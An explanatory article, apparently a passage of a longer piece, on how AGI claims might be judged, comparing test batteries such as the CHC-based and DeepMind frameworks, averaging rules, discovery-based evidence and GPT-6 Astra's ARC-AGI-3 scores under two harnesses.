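# Judging whether AGI has been reached: test batteries and breakthrough discoveries

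## Two ways to recognise general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the range of cognitive abilities that humans have. Authors disagree about which humans and which abilities should be the standard, and no test of AGI is generally accepted. Most proposals for recognising it use one of two methods. One is to give a system a very large number of varied tasks and look for the ones it fails. The other is to wait for an achievement that experts judge exceptional, such as a new physical theory, and treat that as the sign of AGI.

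Both proposals come up in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, a July 2025 interview with the head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Fridman asked how anyone would know that AGI had arrived, and what its "Move 37" might be, referring to a move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo that surprised Go players in 2016. Hassabis, who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%, set a high standard. The system would have to match the cognitive functions of the human brain consistently, without being excellent at some things and badly flawed at others. He suggested checking this with a brute-force test of tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that humans can do. He would also give a few hundred of the world's top experts a month or two with the system, and if none of them found an obvious flaw, he would be fairly confident that it was general.

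Fridman was not sure this would convince anybody. He thought experts might take the system's abilities for granted within weeks and then focus on some weakness, although people have obvious weaknesses too. He wondered whether one or two startling feats would be more convincing than success on 10,000 tasks. Hassabis wanted both kinds of evidence. He would look for "lighthouse moments", such as a new conjecture in physics of the kind Einstein produced, or the invention of a game as deep and elegant as Go. One could even try the physics test on a system trained on nothing written after 1900. He thought a very general system should probably manage several such feats, in more than one domain, and even then he would check it for weaknesses.

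A test battery is a fixed set of tasks that covers many abilities and has a scoring rule stated in advance. It shows breadth, but its examiners usually know the answers already, so even a perfect score reveals little about what the system can do on problems nobody has solved. The breakthrough test, the proposal to recognise AGI by an exceptional creative or scientific achievement, shows depth beyond known answers but is weak evidence of breadth. For example, AlphaGo, the program that played Move 37, could play only Go.

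Science may be an especially poor place to look for breadth. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to develop AI systems by 2050 that can automate Nobel-quality discoveries. King considers science well suited to AI partly because scientific problems are restricted in scope, so a system working on one can ignore most of the rest of the world. If that is right, a machine could meet the challenge and still be unable to handle ordinary life. Almost all people would also fail a test that required a discovery comparable to relativity, yet nobody concludes that most people lack general intelligence.

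### How the definition changes the verdict

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. This omission is common, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) blames much of the confusion over whether AGI exists on people using different definitions without saying so.

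The most permissive definitions of AGI require only generality. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced as early as 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, generality is separate from ability, so the first large language models were general despite being barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow.

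Ethan Mollick sets a higher standard in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, requiring a system to be as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer. After trying Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 on programming, business planning, literary scholarship and academic research, he said it "almost" met this standard. His definition leaves out physical work, dealings with other people and, as he says, most actual jobs. High-level machine intelligence, an older term from expert surveys, includes them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives its definition as a system whose work in most occupations would be no worse than an ordinary person's. This definition requires only typical human performance, not expert performance, but covers a far wider range of work. A system could meet Mollick's definition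 and fail this one, since nurses and electricians do much of their work away from a computer.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that these definitions measure different things. If so, better evidence may not bring them together. Some definitions measure performance on tasks, some measure how much human work is replaced, and others compare a system's profile of abilities with that of a well-educated adult. The AI researcher François Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a high score achieved through enormous amounts of practice counts for little. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers Musser interviewed, similarly objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to learn from the entire internet first.

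To see how much the choice of definition matters, Aguilera Briones tested one strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim held only under the performance family. It did not hold under three others, and under the economic family it could not be decided without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. A sixth, sceptical position does not allow a yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones both chose the definitions and did the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems might well change some of the verdicts. Even then, a system can improve greatly on one of these measures and hardly at all on another.

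### The vocabulary of testing

Aguilera Briones points out that phrases such as "better than the average human" also leave unstated which humans are meant, at which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. Practical tests can partly address this problem by using a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. For example, on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. This result doesn't show how Astra compares with the best human players.

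Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. ARC Prize designed its puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, and AGI Society notes that ARC Prize explicitly warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. The puzzles may measure skill acquisition well but still be a poor test of everything else in the definition.

Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. One is contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a system's training data. A model trained on an exam's answer key can get full marks from memory. Developers can also tune a system to the tests themselves. Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that laboratories need benchmarks but must not overfit to them, and that improving a system's coding, for example, should not weaken its other abilities.

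A jagged profile combines very strong performance on some abilities with weak performance on others. An average score hides which abilities are strong and which are weak, which is what a user would most want to know. For example, when Mollick tested Fable 5.2 by asking for an original piece of research on entrepreneurship, the model found public data on company registration fees in Colorado and the United Kingdom and built a clever study around them. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

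Either approach can still produce false positives and false negatives. A false positive means judging a system to be AGI when it is not. For example, a pocket calculator would pass a test that consisted only of arithmetic. A false negative means failing to recognise AGI where it exists, which was Fridman's worry about the experts. He used himself as an example because some listeners consider him bad at talking. A panel that disqualified every candidate with a visible flaw would have to disqualify him, even though he is human.

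### Four questions for a discovery claim

Unlike a test, a discovery has no answer key to score it against. Anyone who offers a discovery as evidence of general intelligence therefore has to establish separately whether the result is correct, whether it is new, how much of the work the system did, and how much the result matters.

Correctness is easiest to settle in mathematics. A proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check every step. But the statement written in Lean may not be the one mathematicians cared about. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a report on AI-guided proofs in Banach space theory (a branch of analysis), lists several ways an attempt can go wrong: it may contain a plain error, rest on a misreading of the problem or an overlooked hypothesis, or prove only a related statement. The report includes 211 records of partial results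 and presents all its reported attempts as candidates for inspection rather than certified results.

Empirical scientists check a claim by experiment, and a single experiment is seldom enough. King distinguishes three grades of support. A result is repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again under essentially the same conditions, reproducible if it survives a relevant change such as a different operator or instrument, and robust if the conclusion holds across a range of conditions. Automation helps mainly with repeatability, and King notes that a robot can repeat a systematic error very precisely.

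A result can pass every such check without being new. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) notes that machine-generated theorems may compile in Lean and be true "and yet are not new". According to the paper, checking whether a theorem is missing from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, gives false positives for two reasons. Some theorems are missing because they are trivial and nobody bothered to add them, although standard automated tools could prove them at once. Others have been published in ordinary prose but never translated into Lean.

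Newness also comes in degrees. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026, sorts the techniques it found into four grades. One grade, "new combination", covers established ingredients whose combination or application appears new. Much good human mathematics would fall under the same heading, but calling a technique a new combination is a smaller claim than calling it a new method. The study's verdicts need some caution because they come from an initial stage in which an AI system read the proofs and searched the literature, and the later mathematical review did not repeat every search. A search that finds no precedent may have missed one, which is why *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* calls novelty provisional until specialists have gone through the literature.

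Dividing credit between humans and AI is harder. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* reported no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, outside narrow domains where discovery amounts to searching a predefined space. Humans and AI had made many discoveries together, but a sceptic could always say that the humans had made them using AI as a tool. This assessment soon became dated. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and attributed the proof to one of its models.

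Even a claim of that kind can credit a system with work it didn't do. AGI Society reports that, by OpenAI's account, an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proof, while Astra formalised and verified it. Citing the proof as evidence that Astra is AGI would therefore credit Astra with the other model's work. Human contributions can be just as easy to miss, since they often come before the system starts. King notes that automated laboratories may choose their own experiments, but only from a list of actions and measurements that people have already fixed.

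Importance is a matter of judgement, but not merely of taste. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for open problems. Specialists who collaborated on the project assessed five of the system's results and found them all correct, original and nontrivial. For three, they named journals that publish comparable work, including the *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society*. They called another "PhD-level" and the other "moderately difficult". An outside panel might have been less favourable, but the specialists' scale is still helpful because it shows how much room there is between a publishable result and a breakthrough.

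*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) points out that a machine that reliably produced correct proofs would automatically produce valuable knowledge only if correctness alone made a proof valuable. If mathematicians also want ideas they can understand and use elsewhere, a long, opaque proof of a famous theorem may be less valuable than the theorem's fame suggests.

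On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hassabis also distinguished between solving a problem and posing one. He thought AI might eventually solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Coming up with a conjecture seemed to him far harder than proving one, if it had to be one that a mathematician such as Terence Tao would recognise as deep, and he said in 2025 that the systems of the day clearly could not do it. He described a good conjecture as one that splits the space of hypotheses roughly in two, so that the result is useful whether the conjecture turns out true or false.

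## Two test batteries modelled on human cognition

Hassabis's brute-force test would need a list of abilities to cover. Psychologists have spent more than a century compiling such lists for people, and two groups of researchers have adapted their work into test batteries for AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard theory of human intelligence to give an AI system a single percentage score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes comparing systems with a sample of people, one faculty at a time.

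### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They based their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human cognition. The theory grew out of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests by how closely people's scores rise and fall together. For example, if people who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, but less often on a test of mental rotation, the method groups the two vocabulary tests together and puts the mental rotation test in a different group.

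The result is a hierarchy with three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. His version has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as linking unrelated pieces of information in memory, at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this scheme.

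Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from the middle level, leaving out touch and movement, and gave each 10% of the total score. A system that could do all the tasks would score 100% and count as AGI by their definition. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
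| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems without a learned routine | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without invention | 4 | 4 |
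| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, but their scores show how the battery works. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 19 came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind (working out what other people believe), half marks for induction, and none for adaptation (inferring an unstated sorting rule from simple feedback). In hearing, it got full marks for transcribing speech and none for rhythm or musical judgement.

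The zero for long-term memory storage means GPT-5 could not, for example, meet someone one day and know their name the next. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), whose first author also co-wrote the definition, explains that models of the time were "frozen" after training and started afresh with every session. Users could get round this by putting a whole project into the model's context window, the material it can work on at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts are expensive to run and fail on tasks that build up over days or weeks, so a model that relies on them can look more general than it is.

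The battery is a specification with sample questions rather than a fixed set of test items. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. Examiners can rephrase questions or write new ones, which gives some protection against contamination. But two careful examiners could arrive at different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept. They give no margin of error for their 57%, so a difference of a few points between two systems would be hard to interpret.

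Aguilera Briones credits the battery with using a structure that psychologists had settled before the dispute about AGI began, so nobody can quietly drop an ability because a favoured system is bad at it. But the choice of tasks for machines, the weights and the rule for declaring a pass all came later, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe equal weights as one of many reasonable options. General knowledge, literacy and mathematics, the abilities closest to school subjects, accounted for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. Giving them less weight would have lowered GPT-5's score.

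Equal weights don't penalize every weakness equally either, because the abilities overlap. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. They conclude that the models' remaining trouble with visual puzzles probably comes from perception. If so, a model with poor vision loses points under visual processing, again under reasoning, and again under working memory, where visual tasks carry four of the ten points. The reasoning score therefore has a construct validity problem, because it partly measures visual perception.

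The human standard is also less clear than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested dimension, rather than just someone with a college degree. Many graduates would presumably lose points on calculus, musical judgement or the recall of long sequences, so a machine could score below 100% and still do better than most well-educated adults.

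No later model appears to have a published score on this scale. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 can't substitute for one, because its abstract puzzles mainly test reasoning, which is only one of the ten abilities. In October 2025 Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He thought that most of the gaps needed only ordinary engineering and that only memory storage needed a breakthrough. When AI Frontiers later cross-posted Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he added that the newest models had made him more confident in the forecast, but he gave no new scores.

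### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

Adding up ten scores is the same as taking their arithmetic mean, so a high score in one area can offset a low score in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, yet be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". They therefore recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

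Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the total itself. He uses the generalised mean, a family of averages controlled by one number, p. To calculate it for n abilities, one raises each score to the power p, takes the ordinary average of the results, and then takes the p-th root:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

When p is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. M(p) approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest single score as p goes to minus infinity. Fourati averages M(p) over every p from −1 to 1 and calls the result the area under the curve, or AUC.

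To see how much this matters, consider an imaginary system that scores 90 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth.

| Rule | Nine abilities at 90, one at 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 82 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 72 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's AUC | about 70 | 7 | 24 |

The imaginary system's abilities are the same in every row. If the pass mark were 80, it would be AGI under the arithmetic mean and fail under all the other rules. (Fourati gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58, one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues published.)

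Fourati argues for the stricter rules on the grounds that abilities depend on each other. In people, reasoning draws on working memory and learning needs durable storage, so a severe weakness in one ability usually affects others. He compares this to an engineered system whose weakest component limits the whole. The comparison may fit machines less well. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, so it evidently did not need stored memories to solve mathematics problems that fit into one session. The lack of memory would matter much more in a job lasting several weeks. A formula alone therefore cannot settle how heavily to penalise a weakness, because that depends on the work one has in mind.

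The AUC also depends on a technical choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 results from that replacement. Using a number a hundred times larger, which would still be tiny, would have raised the geometric mean to about 25 and increased the AUC too. The same sensitivity explains his finding that a modest improvement in the weakest ability has a large effect. He simulated a successor to GPT-5 that differed only in its memory storage score, which rose from 0 to 30%. On the published scores, this would lift the arithmetic mean from 57 to 60 and the geometric mean from zero to about 54.

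Fourati cites results from other tests to support the AUC. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, and the model's AUC of 24% is closer to those scores than its arithmetic mean is. For GPT-4, he compares an AUC of 7% with a score of about 6% on a hard collection of reasoning tasks. This evidence is weak because percentages on different tests are not on a common scale, and harder puzzles would have lowered the scores without any change in the model.

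Under the strict definition of AGI, the choice of average makes no difference, because each of these averages equals 100 only if all ten scores are 100. The choice matters at lower thresholds. A system with nine perfect scores and one of 50 would reach Khoja's 95% by arithmetic mean, but its harmonic mean would be 91. A system can therefore reach 95% by arithmetic mean with one serious weakness, but not with one ability missing entirely, since a zero would limit its mean to 90.

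Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a related objection about scores within each ability. Two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails only on trivial ones. An examiner who sees only the average cannot tell them apart or predict what will happen when the tasks get harder. Dhar and colleagues would plot success against difficulty and examine the shape of the curve. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues' total nor Fourati's correction contains this information.

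### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier batteries, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their own list also has ten entries, drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic faculties:

- perception, which is taking in and processing sensory information;
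- generation, which is producing speech, text, movements or actions on a computer;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, which is knowing about one's own thinking and controlling it;
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching between ways of thinking.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues offer the list as a hypothesis. They expect a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten to be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

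The two lists differ in ways that would change a system's result. DeepMind's list has no separate entries for mathematics or literacy and treats knowledge of the world as one part of memory, so a model gets less automatic credit for school subjects. It counts attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, although Burnell and colleagues would still measure it across all the tasks. GPT-5 lost seven points for speed on the other battery.

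Their protocol has three stages. Examiners first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate one ability at a time, vary in difficulty and format, and stay private so they cannot leak into training data. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results.

In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). Burnell and colleagues want to include a wide range of people while still capturing abilities that usually develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling. This standard is more definite than "well-educated adult", and probably lower.

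The third stage compares the system's score on each faculty with the human scores. A system that beats 80% of the sample on attention would be at the 80th percentile for that faculty. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary systems and do not profile a real one. The first falls below the human median on at least one faculty and would probably struggle in some real situations. The second is above the median on all ten. The third outperforms almost everyone on every faculty, but Burnell and colleagues would still want to examine it further, because no practical sample is likely to include the full extent of human ability. A sample of a thousand people has only about ten above the 99th percentile on any faculty.

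The second profile describes a machine that is above the median on all ten faculties, which few people are. Half the sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above it on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be larger, but still well below half. Fridman's worry about disqualifying candidates for visible flaws applies here too, though the sample would show how many humans fail.

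Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in such a profile. First, poor prompts or a narrow choice of tasks can make the results uninformative. Second, the tasks may fail to isolate the faculty they are meant to measure, or may have leaked into training data. Third, generative models are partly random, so the same system can get very different results when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. Examiners can reduce this third uncertainty by repeating the test, but repetition does not correct a task that measures the wrong faculty.

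Deciding what to test is also difficult. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and users get the whole system anyway. They admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, the software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools during a test. By the same standard, a person would become more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

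The two batteries could give the same system different scores for memory. Suppose a model cannot retain anything itself but can store notes in a database and look them up. DeepMind's framework concerns what a system can do, whatever the mechanism, so a good enough database could earn a good score. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search tools as contortions that hide a missing ability, and say that looking up facts is no substitute for the integrated memory that real learning requires. DeepMind's approach is more useful for judging whether a product can do a job, while Hendrycks and colleagues' approach is better for finding out what the model itself still lacks.

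Much of DeepMind's battery did not exist when the framework came out. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and noted that many of the good tests in other areas were public and therefore open to contamination. To fill the gaps, Google started a competition on Kaggle, its platform for data science contests. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, inviting researchers to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions. Entries were open from March 17 to April 16, 2026, with results due on June 1. The $200,000 in prizes included $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Because the contest was for test designs, even the winning entries would need the human sample and the independent audit before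 they could be used to assess any AI system.

### Why creativity has no score

DeepMind's ten faculties do not include creativity. Burnell and colleagues explain that researchers commonly call a product creative if it is new and of high quality, but quality is subjective and differs from field to field. Quality is hardest to judge when the product has entirely new features, because there may be nothing suitable to compare it with. They also mention the argument that novelty and quality are general features of intelligent behaviour, in which case creativity would not be a separate faculty.

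They solve this by testing abilities that contribute to creativity. Cognitive flexibility, which includes coming up with a wide variety of ideas, falls under executive functions. The framework covers knowledge of the world and problem solving separately. Hendrycks and colleagues do something similar under memory retrieval, with tasks such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible.

Such tasks are easy to score because an examiner can count the answers and check that they differ, but they reveal little about whether any of the ideas is worth pursuing. A person could list fifty uses for a pencil and never think of a good research question, and the same may be true of a machine. Judging an idea's worth is hardest for the kind of work Hassabis had in mind, such as a deep conjecture, because specialists may need years to see what it leads to.

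A battery that cannot show whether a system produces important new ideas may be good enough if AGI means matching ordinary people, but this limitation is serious if AGI must match what the best human minds have done.

### Do human categories fit machines?

Both batteries use categories that psychologists developed by studying people. CHC theory groups tests by how strongly people's scores on them correlate. If machines' scores follow a different pattern, the categories may not describe machines well.

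Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined the pattern by treating language models as if they were people taking an intelligence test. He points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Principal component analysis measures the strength of this tendency by finding the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. In human studies, this combination, called the general factor, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Psychologists still disagree over whether it reflects a real capacity in the mind or only summarises many overlapping abilities.

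Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Developers had not run every model on every test, so 58% of the scores were missing. For his main analysis he used the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The general factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, far more than it does in people.

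This does not mean that language models have more general intelligence than people do. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and that alone would make the scores rise together. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the general factor's share fell to 77%. Even that 77% may partly result from training on much the same internet text, or from laboratories trying to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Krakauer cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, who found a general factor of about 66% across 591 models. They preferred to call it "achievement" because it resembled acquired knowledge and they saw little evidence that the models could reason about new problems.

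The five benchmarks are also narrower than a human intelligence test. All of them use text, and none tests hearing or the ability to remember something the next day. A strong general factor among text tests doesn't measure memory storage, on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a weakening of the general factor after September 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. On four of the benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among the newest group. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised, with some better at deep reasoning and others at broad recall.

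The evidence for this decline is weak. The newest group contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. With four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. When he added the models one at a time to a growing pool, the general factor never fell to 90% and ended at 93%. Saturation, where scores are too close to the maximum for a test to separate systems, could also contribute to the decline. Once nearly every new model scores over 90% on a benchmark, the small differences that remain may be mostly noise, which does not correlate across benchmarks.

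His analysis of the correlations between benchmarks that remain after subtracting the general factor bears more directly on the human categories. Most of these correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction would produce an average of roughly −0.25 whatever the data, because the general factor gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so each model's remainders add up to about zero. The negative average is therefore not evidence of trade-offs between abilities.

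The way the benchmarks paired up is more informative. Competition mathematics paired with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. The human-based list would put both mathematics tests under mathematical ability. They fell into different pairs among these models, apparently because competition mathematics needs long reasoning at the edge of what models can do, while school arithmetic needs reliable step-by-step execution. The pairs were also unstable, as the correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 in the earlier group of models to 0.13 in the next. With so few models, either result could change as more data come in, but they are a reason not to assume that a machine's score on one mathematics test predicts its score on another in the way a person's would.

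Dhar and colleagues would do without such categories. In their view, examiners can measure how broadly and reliably a system performs without assuming that an inner trait called intelligence explains that performance, or that a fixed set of tasks will always represent it. But someone must still choose a representative range of tasks, which raises the same arguments as choosing ten abilities and their weights.

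A simpler defence of both batteries is that a list of human abilities is a reasonable checklist for testing whether a machine can do what people can do, even if machines' abilities are organised quite differently. Burnell and colleagues take roughly this position. They expect that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to AI and that AI may have abilities people lack. How examiners group the items matters only when a system passes some but not all of them, because the grouping determines how much each failure counts against the system and whether success on one task is good evidence about the next.

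## GPT-6 Astra and the tests it nearly completed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The most attention went to its score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games that ARC Prize uses to measure how efficiently a system learns. On the same day, ARC Prize published a second score of 62.7% for the same model on the same hidden games. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things.

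### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to work out what these controls do, what the rules are and how to win. In one game, the player turns out to be in a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the test, explains that the designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green meaning "go". A player should need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and purposeful behaviour. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games. ARC Prize keeps 55 hidden for testing commercial models and another 55 for its prize competition. It made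 these 110 games harder than the public ones and gave them largely different rules, so that practising on the public games would help little.

To measure human performance, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. The paper reports 2,893 attempts by 486 participants at 414 candidate games. Each person could try a game only once, and usually about ten people tried each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

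This rule is the basis of ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person solves far fewer. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the public games, where players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took. The median player's count is the human baseline, and if there are two middle players, ARC Prize uses the slower one. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a player can think for as long as it likes without penalty. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula:

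level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline for the fourth level of a five-level game is 20 actions and an AI takes 25, the ratio is 0.8, which is squared to give a level score of 64%. Taking 40 actions would give 25%, and taking 10 would give 400%, but ARC Prize caps the level score at 115% so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. Later levels carry more weight. The fourth carries 4/15 of the total, so a level score of 64% adds about 17 points to a game score out of 100. An AI that completes the first four levels but not the fifth cannot score more than 67% for the game, however few actions it takes. The overall score is the average across all games.

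An AI that finished every level but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would therefore score 25%. A low score can mean that a system learns slowly, not that it cannot solve the games.

An online commenter, momom2, called the launch comparison between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to get the result it wanted. The criticism of the 100% is fair, because ARC Prize selected games that people had solved and took its baseline only from players who succeeded. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. But this selection does not explain why AI models initially scored under 1%, which is far below even the 48% average.

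### One model, two scores

The April revision of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that the best score at the benchmark's release in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By the end of July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 about 30%. Astra's 62.7% can be compared with these scores because ARC Prize measured it with its Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface.

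The Standard harness shows the model the state of the game and asks for its next action. It passes any notes in the model's reply on to the next turn, but not the model's private reasoning. When OpenAI examined Sol's attempts in July, it found that the model had to work out the game again on every turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes, without the plans behind those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

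ARC Prize's other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses two features that OpenAI offers to developers. One preserves the model's private reasoning between actions. The other, called compaction, shortens a long history so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results and the cost of each run at six settings for how much private reasoning the model does. The table rounds these costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

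| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
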